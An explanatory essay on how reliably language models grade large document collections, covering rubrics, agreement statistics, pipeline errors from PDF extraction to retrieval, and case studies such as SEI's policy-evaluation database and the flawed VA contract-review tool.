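# Reliability limits of language models that grade large document collections

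## What it means for a language model to grade a document collection

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. When it is given instructions and a document, it can continue with a judgement about the document. A ministry can therefore use one to sort its grant reports, a bank its contracts, and a regulator its filings. People did this work by hand long before, and social scientists, who call it text annotation or content analysis, have written extensively about how hard it is to do well. Models are attractive mostly because they can handle large collections. People take months to read a whole corpus, meaning every document in the collection, and two people rarely read it in quite the same way.

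A hypothetical agency holds 10,000 programme reports, each about 20,000 words long, and wants to know whether each programme consulted the people it affected. Nobody has time to read 200 million words, so the agency asks a language model. The model works from the text alone, without visiting programme sites or asking a report's author what a sentence meant.

### How the model takes in text and produces it

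Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token in Anthropic's Claude models is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) compare this to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. The language model uses thousands of features that it computes from the text, and its possible outcomes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. Their important caveat for grading is that the model produces the most likely continuation, which is not necessarily the correct label.

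The prompt is the text given to the model, here the agency's instructions plus one report. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's flagship models have context windows of up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Fang and colleagues estimate 120 to 150 tokens for every 100 words, so one of the agency's reports takes 24,000 to 30,000 tokens and fits easily, but all 10,000 would take at least 240 million and do not fit. The agency therefore sends each report in a separate request, and the model carries nothing over from one request to the next. Unlike a human reader, it cannot remember how it settled an earlier hard case.

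Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, it picks "yes" about seven times in ten at temperature 1 and almost always near 0. Fang and colleagues advise a temperature of 0 for consistent labels, but some newer models don't allow it. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default, according to Anthropic's platform notes, and a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error message that allows only the value 1. Anthropic also warns that even at temperature 0, identical inputs may produce different outputs, partly because of how servers handle requests.

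### From a rubric to a label

The agency first needs a rubric, which defines the labels in writing and gives the rules for choosing among them. Without one, a model will still answer a question as loose as "did they consult people?", but nobody will know what the answer means. Fang and colleagues work through a real rubric that scores how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, a goal with some detail and some vagueness scores 1, and a goal that names the tutorial and the five assigned articles to read for it scores 2. The rubric states what it measures, defines it, and gives an example for each score.

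The agency's rubric is simpler. A report gets the label "yes" if it describes at least one occasion on which programme staff asked affected people for their views. Otherwise it gets "no". Telling people about a decision does not count as asking them. (Notice that "no" covers a report that admits nobody asked, and also a report that never mentions the subject.)

The prompt then contains the rubric, the report, and a description of the answer the agency wants. A model answering in free prose might write "two" in one answer and "this conversation scores a 2" in the next, which makes the answers hard to compile in a spreadsheet. Fang and colleagues recommend structured output, which forces the model to fill in set fields. The agency asks for the label, a short reason, and a sentence from the report as evidence.

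Suppose a report on a well-drilling programme contains this sentence: "In March the team met residents of three villages and moved two wells at their request." The model returns "yes", gives as its reason that staff heard residents' views and changed the plan, and copies out the sentence. It generates the label, reason and quotation by the same token-by-token prediction. The reason and quotation help a person check the label against the report, but they don't record the computation that produced the label. A model can also produce a quotation that appears nowhere in the document, which is a form of hallucination.

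### Three questions about one grade

Once that "yes" is in its spreadsheet, the agency can ask three separate questions: whether the report describes what happened, whether the grade follows from the report, and whether the same request would produce the same grade again.

Suppose the March meetings never took place, and the programme manager, late with the report, pasted the sentence in from the previous year's. The model's "yes" follows from the text, and the model would give the same answer on all twenty runs. That answer is still wrong about the villages, and even a skilled reader could not discover this from the report alone. The opposite error can occur when a team holds the meetings but the author leaves them out.

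Now suppose the meetings took place and the report's sentence about them is true, but the model mistakes them for information sessions, at which staff merely announced where the wells would go. It returns "no" all twenty times. The grade is consistent, but it doesn't follow from the report, because residents whose request moved two wells had clearly given their views.

The report may also be true and the model's "yes" correct, but when the agency loses the file and sends the request again, the model answers "no". The agency got the correct grade the first time partly by luck, because it would have recorded the wrong one if the runs had come in the other order.

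These failures need different fixes. Running the model ten times and taking the majority answer might help with the lost file, but it would only confirm the invented meetings. A site visit would expose the invented meetings but wouldn't correct a model that misreads the word "met".

All three questions arise in a Stockholm Environment Institute project that scored 2,164 policy evaluations and audits from 116 countries on a scale from 0 to 100. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) reports that a language model first extracted 81,758 short summaries from the documents, with about 85% agreement with human coding, which bears on whether the output follows from the text. To sort the summaries into categories, the team chose smaller trained classifiers over a language model, partly to reduce cost and energy use and partly because a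 language model could give different results on different runs. Dzebo and Kappe concede that, below the top two tiers, a low score may reflect an unsuccessful policy, incomplete reporting, or both. Better extraction and classification would not resolve this ambiguity, because it comes from what the evaluators and auditors wrote.

Writers use the word "grounded" for both of the first two questions, which tends to blur them. When Anthropic speaks of grounding a model's response in evidence, it means supplying documents for the model to draw on. Philosophers use the word in an older sense. In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem of how symbols that a system manipulates by rules come to be connected to the things they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes referential grounding as anchoring a representation in the world rather than in further representations.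 *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models work on texts whose human authors had already made that connection, and that the models can only subtract from it.

The "yes" about the fictitious meetings is well grounded under the first usage but ungrounded under the second. Two separate terms avoid this confusion. An output is source-supported if it follows from the document the model received, whether or not the document is true. The grounding gap is the difference between what is written in documents and what people did, and a model that has only the text cannot detect it.

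### Reliability and validity

Exam designers distinguish reliability, which means getting the same result on repetition, from validity, which means that the result means what its users take it to mean. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon give an extreme example of reliability without validity. An AI marker that simply measured the length of essays would be highly reproducible but almost useless as a measure of writing quality. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run a company that sells AI-assisted marking, report that their AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do. Markers that measured only length would also agree with one another, so this finding alone doesn't show validity. Their better evidence is that the AI judges pick the same essay of a pair as human judges 82–83% of the time, while two humans match about 85% of the time.

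In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, Williamson notes that agreement with human marks is not enough on its own to establish validity, according to both research and industry guidance. She also notes that older marking engines, which use features chosen by their designers, always give the same output for the same script, while systems built on large language models will "not necessarily" do so.

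For the agency, reliability means whether sending the same request again would produce the same grades. Validity depends on what the agency claims. To claim that a certain share of its *reports describe* consultation, it needs only grades that follow from the reports. To claim that a certain share of its *programmes consulted* people, it also needs the reports to be true and reasonably complete. The spreadsheet is identical in both cases, and it is easy to move from the first claim to the second without noticing.

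### Counting right and wrong labels

To find out how often grades follow from reports, the agency needs something to compare them with. It draws 200 reports at random and has trained staff label them under the same rubric, by a stated procedure. These are reference labels; Fang and colleagues call them gold labels, and they insist on keeping the documents concerned out of the prompt's examples, since a model that has seen the answers will look better than it is. The comparison, with invented numbers, comes out like this:

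| | Reference label "yes" | Reference label "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model label "yes" | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Model label "no" | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match, which is 32 plus 144 out of 200, or 88%. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, 32 out of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 144 out of 160, or 90%. Prevalence is the true share of a population that has the property, estimated from the sample at 40 out of 200, or 20%. That estimate is valid only because the agency drew the sample at random. Fang and colleagues suggest balancing the labels in a test set so that rare ones are tested adequately. This is sensible for testing a model, but the set then no longer shows how common each label is.

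Whether such figures are good enough depends on the task. Evaluators at the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) considered a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 potentially sufficient for a first search of the literature. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" labels that are right, here 32 out of 48, or 67%. The agency's model would meet both thresholds, but the group wants higher values for judging whether a portfolio of activities has met its targets, and the agency's question looks more like that task.

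Accuracy can also flatter. A model that stamped "no" on all 200 reports without reading them would be 80% accurate, simply because most reports are a "no". Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by asking how much better the match is than two careless labellers would manage. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the model labels 24% of reports "yes" and the staff label 20% "yes". If each had labelled reports at random at those rates, both would say "yes" on 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of reports and both "no" on 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, for a chance agreement of 65.6%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. The stamping machine's kappa is exactly 0. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The agency's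 model and staff disagree on 12% of reports, about a third of the 34.4% that random labelling would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on prevalence. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 5% of reports describe consultation, accuracy rises slightly to 89.5% and kappa drops to 0.39. *Same question, different history* (2026) contains a real example, in which two models from different developers coded tens of thousands of AI-written answers for a category that applied to about 5% of them. The models agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.60. Neither number is misleading if readers also know how rare the category is, which they can calculate when an agency publishes all four cells of its table.

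The reference labels are less reliable than they appear in the table. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies to 13 models, three doctoral students and a pool of 165 crowd workers, all with the same written rules. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the disagreements were concentrated on the same texts. The students were the researchers themselves, and they worked mostly from rules they had reconstructed from published articles with a model's help, which might have made the rules suit the models. But a repeat with the original, more detailed rules from three of the studies gave the same main result. When a model and a reference label differ, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rubric may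 allow both readings. Some of the agency's 24 mismatches are probably reports on which two careful staff members would also have disagreed, and those call for a clearer rubric.

Nobody can detect the pasted-in sentence about the March meetings from any figure in the table, either. The staff who set the reference labels read the same report as the model, so both would write "yes" and the report would be added to the 32 in the top left cell.

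## From file to grade: the steps and what each can lose

The staff open the report as a PDF and look at its pages, but the model gets text that other software has extracted from the PDF. That software may also have split the text into pieces and discarded most of them. Engineers call this process a pipeline, and the agency's has six steps: extracting text from the file, splitting it into passages, retrieving the passages that seem relevant, assembling the prompt, getting a label with its evidence, and combining labels into a result for the whole document.

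Information lost at one step usually stays lost, and under the agency's rubric these losses mostly shift grades towards "no". If the sentence about the March meetings is lost before the text reaches the model, "no" is the correct label for the remaining text.

Suppose that extraction preserves the crucial sentence in 97% of the reports that contain one, splitting leaves it intact in 98% of those, retrieval finds it in 90% of what remains, and the model recognises it in 94% of the cases where it is in the prompt. Multiplied together, these invented rates give 80%, the sensitivity in the agency's table. A flawless model would raise that only to 86%. Before paying for a better model, the agency should take the eight reports that its model missed and look for the sentence in the extracted text, then in the passages, then in the prompt. The first place where the sentence is missing shows which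 step lost it.

### Getting the text out of the file

A PDF records where to draw each character on a page, but often not which characters belong to the same paragraph or table cell, so extraction software has to infer the grouping. A scanned page is only a picture, so it needs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of letters into text. Many newer systems do this with vision-language models, language models that also accept images.

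The newer systems make errors that are harder to notice. When an older OCR program cannot read a smudged word, it often produces something like "c0nsu1ted", which looks wrong. A vision-language model may write a plausible word instead. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. When the researchers altered individual characters, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system did. An English grant report should be easier than these difficult scripts, but *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) points out that the common benchmarks were never designed to test whether a model copies text as written or silently corrects it. Such a correction could remove a misspelling in a name that an auditor might want to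 see.

Parsers also make errors on clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports an omitted sidebar, a changed percentage in a business plan, a changed paragraph number in a legal text, and a pressure value that is off by six orders of magnitude. Errors like these probably wouldn't change the agency's consultation label, but they might change a label that depends on a budget figure.

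The best extraction software is good but not close to perfect. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 configurations on 4,317 pages. The best specialised program scored 90.1 out of 100 and the best general-purpose model 85.7. (LlamaIndex produced the benchmark and also makes the winning program, so the ranking deserves some caution.) One critical error, such as a wrong value in a form, is meant to lower a page's score by at least ten points however long the page is, so the scores are not percentages of words copied correctly. On one page a program invented a whole table of percentages. An older metric gave both that output and a correct one 98.6, while the new metric gave them 58.7 and 100. Scores varied most on charts, from 1.2 to 92.6, partly because several programs' default settings describe a chart without extracting its data. If a report records attendance at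 village meetings only in a bar chart, the grading model may never receive the numbers.

Counting the extracted words per page will reveal a failed scan, such as a 60-page report that yields only 400 words. But to check for smaller errors, such as a changed percentage, someone has to compare the extracted text with the original on a random sample of pages.

### Splitting and searching

A single agency report fits into a large context window, so the agency could skip the next two steps. Many systems split documents anyway, either to save money or because a smaller model later in the process accepts only short inputs. Splitting one report into 500-token passages produces 48 to 60 passages.

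A passage can lose the context that gave it its meaning. Suppose the heading "Postponed to next year" falls at the end of one passage, and the next begins "Meetings with residents of three villages to choose the well sites." On its own, the second passage looks like a record of meetings that took place. The model returns "yes" and quotes a sentence that is in the report, so an automatic check of the quotation finds nothing wrong. Only someone who reads the sentence in its original place in the report will notice the error. Overlapping passages make such cuts less frequent but don't eliminate them.

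Retrieval then searches the passages and sends only the best matches to the model. Some search methods count shared words. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Either method can miss the right passage. The sentence about the March meetings describes consultation without using the word, so a shared-word search for "consultation" would miss it.

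*Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) traces one error through three steps. A question concerned a story about a virus infection. OCR had merged the story into a block headed "Purpose and reading note" and lost its identifier. The search then shortlisted three passages that did not include the story, and the system solved a problem about potted flowers instead. The researchers chose this single case after seeing the failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. It does show that the result can look ordinary, because the last step did its arithmetic on a real passage.

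Scrambled structure may do more harm than missing text. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) compares damaging a page's structure with erasing an equal area of the page. Structural damage made retrieval much worse than erasure did, with both extraction programs and both search methods tested. The search covered only the page that held the answer, which should be easier than searching a full report.

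The agency can measure this step separately by having staff mark the relevant sentence in, say, fifty reports that describe consultation, then count how often the shortlist contains it. If the shortlist contains it for 45 of the reports, retrieval limits sensitivity to about 90%, no matter which model reads the shortlist.

### The prompt, the label and the evidence

The prompt combines the rubric with the text that remains after the earlier steps. If that text is too long, some software returns an error, which is inconvenient but safe. Other software cuts off the end and continues, and the resulting label doesn't show that this truncation happened. The agency can detect it by recording the number of characters extracted and the number sent for every document, and investigating any unintended difference.

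Even when a definition reaches the model, the model may not follow it when choosing a label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tests this with three political-science codebooks (social scientists' term for rubrics) by reassigning definitions so that they conflict with the original labels. The models rarely treated the new definitions as authoritative. So an institution that gives a familiar word an unusual meaning has reason to suspect that the model is still using the familiar one. A simple test is to replace the label names with codes such as L001, keep the definitions the same, and see what changes. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, did this with two published codebooks and found no sign that misleading names were causing the errors they had seen.

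The evidence sentence helps catch some failures. Software can search for it in the extracted text, and if it isn't there, the model has altered or invented it. But the search will also find a sentence that the extraction software invented, so some checks have to use the original page. A "no" usually comes with no sentence to check, so for those reports the agency needs a record of which passages the model received.

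### Combining passages into a score

If the model labels each of a report's fifty passages separately, those labels must be combined into one. The agency's rubric requires at least one occasion of consultation, so the natural rule is to label the whole report "yes" if any passage is labeled "yes". But if the model wrongly labels just 1% of irrelevant passages "yes", and those errors are independent, a report with fifty irrelevant passages has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting at least one false "yes". Averaging the labels would instead tend to miss real consultation, because one meeting among fifty passages barely changes the average. The agency would notice either problem if it compared the model's labels for whole reports with the staff's, but not if it checked only passages.

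The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) has published enough about its pipeline for readers to follow a document from file to score. Its researchers began with a small pilot of the SEI AI Reader, a tool that uses models such as ChatGPT to extract information from policy documents. They analysed four documents by hand and with the tool, using 12 variables and 46 questions (Kappe and Dzebo, 2025, *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?*). They ran each document about ten times and kept revising the prompts. Their first questions were broad and produced generic, repetitive answers or none. Wording also affected the number of results. A broad, unstructured query with a broad question returned about 36, many of them irrelevant, while a structured query with a narrower question returned about 28 better ones. Narrowing the query as well reduced the count to about 24 and made the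 results worse.

The tool agreed with the human analysis about 85% of the time on average, and its consistency across runs ranged from 69% to 90% depending on the document. Kappe and Dzebo observed no hallucinations, and suggest that requiring page references and direct quotations prevented them. These results are encouraging for a pilot, but four documents are too few to support strong conclusions. The team was also refining its prompts to match the human answers it used for scoring, which tends to inflate measured agreement. Because the prompts kept changing, the consistency figures reflect changes in wording as well as ordinary run-to-run variation.

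The full project became the Outcomes and Process Evidence from Reviews and Audits (OPERA) database, which Dzebo and Kappe described in August 2026. They still report about 85% agreement between extraction and human coding, which appears to be the pilot's figure. They made what they call the decisive improvement before any model read the documents for content, by removing headers, footers and margin text, extracting tables and figures separately with three models, and merging everything into a cleaner format. The mean number of summaries per document then rose from 21 to 35. More summaries are not necessarily better, but the balance between policy outcomes and policy processes also improved. Someone reading only the original summaries could not have known that a cleaner file would yield so many more.

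Nine trained classifiers then sort the summaries, one for each variable, such as effectiveness or stakeholder engagement. Each converts a summary into an embedding and applies logistic regression. The classifiers can take in only 512 tokens, so when the team added background about a policy's aims, it often crowded out other text, and the results were mixed. Adding the language model's justification for extracting a passage worked better, raising accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. But because the classifiers then rely partly on that justification, a persuasive but mistaken one could let an extraction error lead to a wrong category.

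Each category is worth points. An "effective" policy earns 90 on the effectiveness variable, a partially effective one 60, and an "ineffective" one 5. Outcomes and processes can each contribute up to 50 points to the document score, with bonuses when several summaries reach the top categories. Low confidence in the classifications lowers the score. The final score, from 0 to 100, places the document in one of five tiers: Elite (90 or more), Gold (75–89), Good (50–74), Moderate (25–49) and Poor (below 25), so a single point can change a document's tier. For processes, the score uses the strongest evidence on each of five stages, from agenda-setting to engagement. If extraction loses the only good passage about a stage, that stage contributes nothing, as if the evaluators had never written about it. Only a quarter of the documents cover all five stages.

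Some of the published figures disagree with one another:

| | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,164, and once 2,839 | 2,164 |
| Mean test accuracy of the classifiers | 90% | 84.8% (average of nine) |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 81.1% and 100% | 78.6% and 90.1% |
| Mean summaries per document | 35 | 37.8 |
| Total summaries | 81,758 | 81,758, but the three types add up to 85,211 |

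The database has 1,533 audits and 631 evaluations, for a total of 2,164 documents. Dividing the 81,758 summaries by that total gives 37.8, the mean in the table. The figure of 2,839 appears only in a remark about the tiers and fits neither calculation. For the accuracy figures, the table is the safer source because it gives confidence intervals and the size of each test, between 67 and 102 summaries. It lists agenda-setting at 79.7%, while the text has 100%. The text may have kept numbers from an earlier version, which might also explain the difference between 35 and 37.8. The extra 3,453 summaries remain unexplained.

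The 85% covers only the step from summary to category. If 85% of summaries were faithful to their documents, 85% of categories were right, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 72% of documents would have both a faithful summary and the right category. That is a rough guess, since the pilot did not score individual summaries this way. The project could replace it with a measurement by having people categorise a sample directly from the original documents.

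### The Veterans Affairs contracts

SEI spent months on definitions and comparisons before it scaled up. A 2025 contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) involved almost none of this work. President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and the VA has about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on March 17. On his second day, he finished the first version of a tool to find dispensable contracts, using AI to help write the code. The investigative newsroom ProPublica later obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged.

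The tool made two passes over each contract, first to extract details such as its total value and then to decide whether it was "munchable", meaning a candidate for cancellation. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters, which ProPublica puts at about 2,500 words. One of the agency's reports would have lost seven-eighths of its text. OpenAI offered models that accepted inputs more than 50 times as long, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. The first pages of a contract contain only sparse summary information. The prompt called for cancelling contracts that involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but the tool flagged very few on those grounds, and procurement experts considered such information very unlikely to appear so early in a document.

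The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Sorting the spreadsheet by value would have made the error easy to see, because more than a thousand identical entries, totaling roughly $37 billion, would have appeared together. The correct values were also available in a public database.

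In the second pass, the prompt told the model to spare contracts that supported "direct patient care". It listed examples of such care but left much to the model's judgement, and it did not define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" or DEI. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes the underlying scale, which ran from bedside nurses to services "multiple layers removed from veterans care". The model wrongly placed internet service for VA offices at the far end of that scale. For another contract, it filled in every field with "not found" and flagged it anyway, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". That contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. A rule that withholds a verdict when the extracted fields are empty would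 have prevented this error.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes were made" and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." According to him, VA staff later corrected the wrong values, and no contract ended without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and that the VA won't cancel services to veterans, or work it cannot do itself, unless it has a contingency plan.

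It is unclear how much harm the tool did. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. Reporters found at least two dozen of these on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. Staff may have cancelled some of those for other reasons, but the human review was not always thorough. VA employees recalled earlier rounds, before Lavingia arrived, in which they had to justify a contract in 255 characters or fewer, and one employee had only a few hours to do it.

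### Why a better model cannot repair an undefined term

A newer model given the whole contract would have avoided many of these errors. It would probably have found the ceiling lifts and the right dollar value, but it could not have determined whether the VA wanted to count the lifts' maintenance as direct patient care. Two departments could send the same contract with the same prompt, even if one counts only work that clinicians do and the other also counts the equipment they rely on. The departments would need opposite labels, and no model can reliably give both the right one, because it receives identical text from each.

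*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) separates two sources of error. An operationalisation error is a failure to apply a definition correctly, and a conceptualisation error comes from an incomplete definition. The paper compares four real codebooks for the word "protest". One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters, while another sets no minimum and includes violence. The codebooks also differ on whether labour strikes count. An article about angry young people smashing shop windows would therefore be a protest under some codebooks but not others, and each codebook may be right for its own purpose.

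The agency has a term like this in its own rubric, which speaks of "affected people" without defining them. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 reports describe asking residents for their views, and another 600 describe asking only local officials. The agency had residents in mind, but the model and the staff both count officials. Write *t* for the share that the agency wants to know, *r* for the share under the rubric as people read it, and *m* for the share that the model reports. Then

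m − t = (m − r) + (r − t)

Here *t* is 20% and *r* is 26%. If the model reports 28%, the total error is 8 percentage points, 2 from misapplying the rubric and 6 from the rubric itself. A better model can lower the reported figure only to 26%. Statistical correction has the same limit, because the usual methods estimate the model's average error from a sample of reference labels and subtract it, and the staff who set those labels counted the officials too.

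Halterman and Keith found the same pattern in simulations. Each used 10,000 machine labels and 1,000 human labels, and they ran each one 250 times. With a complete codebook, correction gave the right answer on average, and a more accurate model narrowed the uncertainty. When the codebook didn't say whether violent events counted, the answer was wrong at every level of model accuracy. The omission mattered so much because they had built the simulated data so that violent and peaceful protests had opposite effects. A rubric gap affecting ten of 10,000 reports would hardly change the answer.

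Analysts used to discover gaps in a codebook almost by accident, when human coders asked questions such as whether strikes count. A model told to return a label generally does so without asking, which Halterman and Keith call failing silently. To expose the gaps, they propose having two experts label the same documents independently, using only the written codebook. The experts should agree almost perfectly. Published codebooks can fall well short of that. Tai and Li cite a codebook for statements about European summits. Its original coders reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Much of what the original coders knew was probably never written down, so a model given only the codebook would lack it too.

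Rewording a codebook helps once someone has found a gap in it. In a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, Tai and Li noticed that a body found with bullet wounds could count as an assassination even when nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. They added a condition requiring signs of such targeting and gave the "Other" category clearer rules. On 1,045 held-out documents, the F1 score for "Other", which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The model reproduced the reference labels better, but experts on political violence would still need to judge whether the new boundary is right. Tai and Li left another weak category alone because near-identical reports about soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses had received different reference labels, so rewording the codebook to fit those labels would have been pointless.

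The revisions to the Pakistan codebook also helped a second model. But in the codebook on European summits, a clarification improved one model's labels for shared credit and made the other's worse. An institution that rewrites its rubric therefore has to test the new wording on the model it will use.

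## Why documents can differ from practice

The grounding gap leads to errors in both directions. A report may describe consultation that never took place, like the invented March meetings, or leave out consultation that did.

To illustrate how large the two errors can be with a new set of invented numbers, suppose that 5,000 of the agency's 10,000 programmes consulted the people they affected. Of the reports on those programmes, 90% mention consultation, as do 30% of the reports on programmes that consulted nobody. Suppose also that the agency's model now makes no mistakes, so every label matches the report.

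| | Programme consulted | Programme did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report describes consultation, model label "yes" | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Report does not, model label "no" | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Of 10,000 programmes, the model marks 6,000 as having consulted, but 1,500 of those did not. It also misses 500 that consulted without documenting it. Its labels therefore match practice for 80% of programmes, even though it reads every document correctly. Rerunning the model, clarifying the rubric or adding a second reader would not reveal the 2,000 errors, because they come from differences between the documents and practice.

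The agency would report that 60% of programmes consulted people, when 50% did. Write *p* for the share of programmes that consulted, *s* for the share of those whose reports mention it, and *f* for the share of the other programmes whose reports mention it anyway. The share of reports that describe consultation is then

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

which here is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6. The agency can learn only *q* from its corpus. It would also see 60% if 6,000 programmes had consulted and every author had told the truth, or if authors had written about consultation in 60% of reports regardless of what happened. To tell these cases apart it needs *s* and *f*, which are the sensitivity of the reports and one minus their specificity. They depend on the authors, and the model has no influence on them.

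### What authors leave out, carry over and fill in

The simplest reason documents differ from practice is that authors leave things out, because they run out of time or space or don't think readers will care. A low grade may therefore reflect incomplete reporting, as Dzebo and Kappe acknowledge about their own scores. Medicine has some of the best measurements of this difference because researchers can record a consultation and compare it with the notes.

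For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. A senior clinician identified 1,230 points whose omission could harm a patient or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of these correctly, omitted 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. One patient said they still felt nauseous, but the notes said they denied nausea. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so ordinary notes may be worse. Accuracy ranged from about 36% to 89% depending on which junior doctor took the notes. If the agency's report writers differ that much, one programme could easily get a lower grade than another because its manager writes less detailed reports.

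Even within one set of records, the gap between documents and practice depends on the question. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, covers a study that checked medical records against audio recordings. When doctors gave advice on stopping smoking, the records mentioned it only 31% of the time, with a specificity of 99%. For blood pressure measurement, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 93%. By the formula, if half of all patients received smoking advice, a perfect reader of the records would report it for 16% of all patients. If half had their blood pressure measured, the same reader would report it for 45%.

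Documents can also contain text that was once true but is now outdated. On one of the filmed rounds, a patient heard that a procedure had gone well the day before, but the note for that round listed it as planned for the day of the round. Treloar and colleagues suggest that one possible cause of such errors is copying and pasting, which carries old text into each new note. The agency's programme manager similarly reused text from last year's report.

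A document can also report planned work as completed. Suppose a manager drafts the final report from the funding proposal and changes "the team will meet residents" to "the team met residents" without checking whether the meeting took place. Opening the original file would reveal that a passage had been separated from its heading when the document was split, but it would not reveal this error, because the original file contains it.

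Formulaic language is harder to interpret, because writers often use it without meaning to assert every part of it. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient visits. They told the doctors that the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, but didn't mention that it would compare this with their notes. The notes listed a median of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, as discussed with the patient, while recordings of the visits supported a median of five. The researchers could confirm 38.5% of the documented discussions and 53.2% of the documented examinations that an observer could have seen.

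More than half of the notes contained a standard phrase saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim about all 14 systems. Ignoring that phrase raises the confirmed share of discussions from 38.5% to 54.2%, so stock wording explains only part of the gap. The researchers gave doctors the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could belong to several systems. However, three of the original 12 doctors withdrew after learning the study's real purpose, and the doctors were all trainees in a single programme, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

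Doctors mostly did the examinations that mattered for the patient's complaint and recorded the rest without doing them. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the researchers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented abdominal or genitourinary examinations and 27 of 33 documented ear, nose or throat examinations. A model that grades such notes for thoroughness would give full credit for both kinds of entry.

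Medicare's payment rules had encouraged this since 1995 by tying doctors' pay to what they documented. A required heading on consultation in a grant report creates similar, though probably weaker, pressure.

### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures, such as policies, offices and procedures, because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. To keep those benefits without disrupting the work, organisations decouple the structures from it, so the structures stop governing what people do.

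A document can differ from practice without anyone lying. A well-drilling programme might have a consultation policy, a consultation officer and an annual consultation plan, and its report might describe all three accurately while engineers choose the well sites as they did before. Under the agency's rubric, that report should get a "no" because it describes no occasion on which staff asked residents anything. It would get a "yes" under a looser rubric whose question was whether the programme "has a process for consultation".

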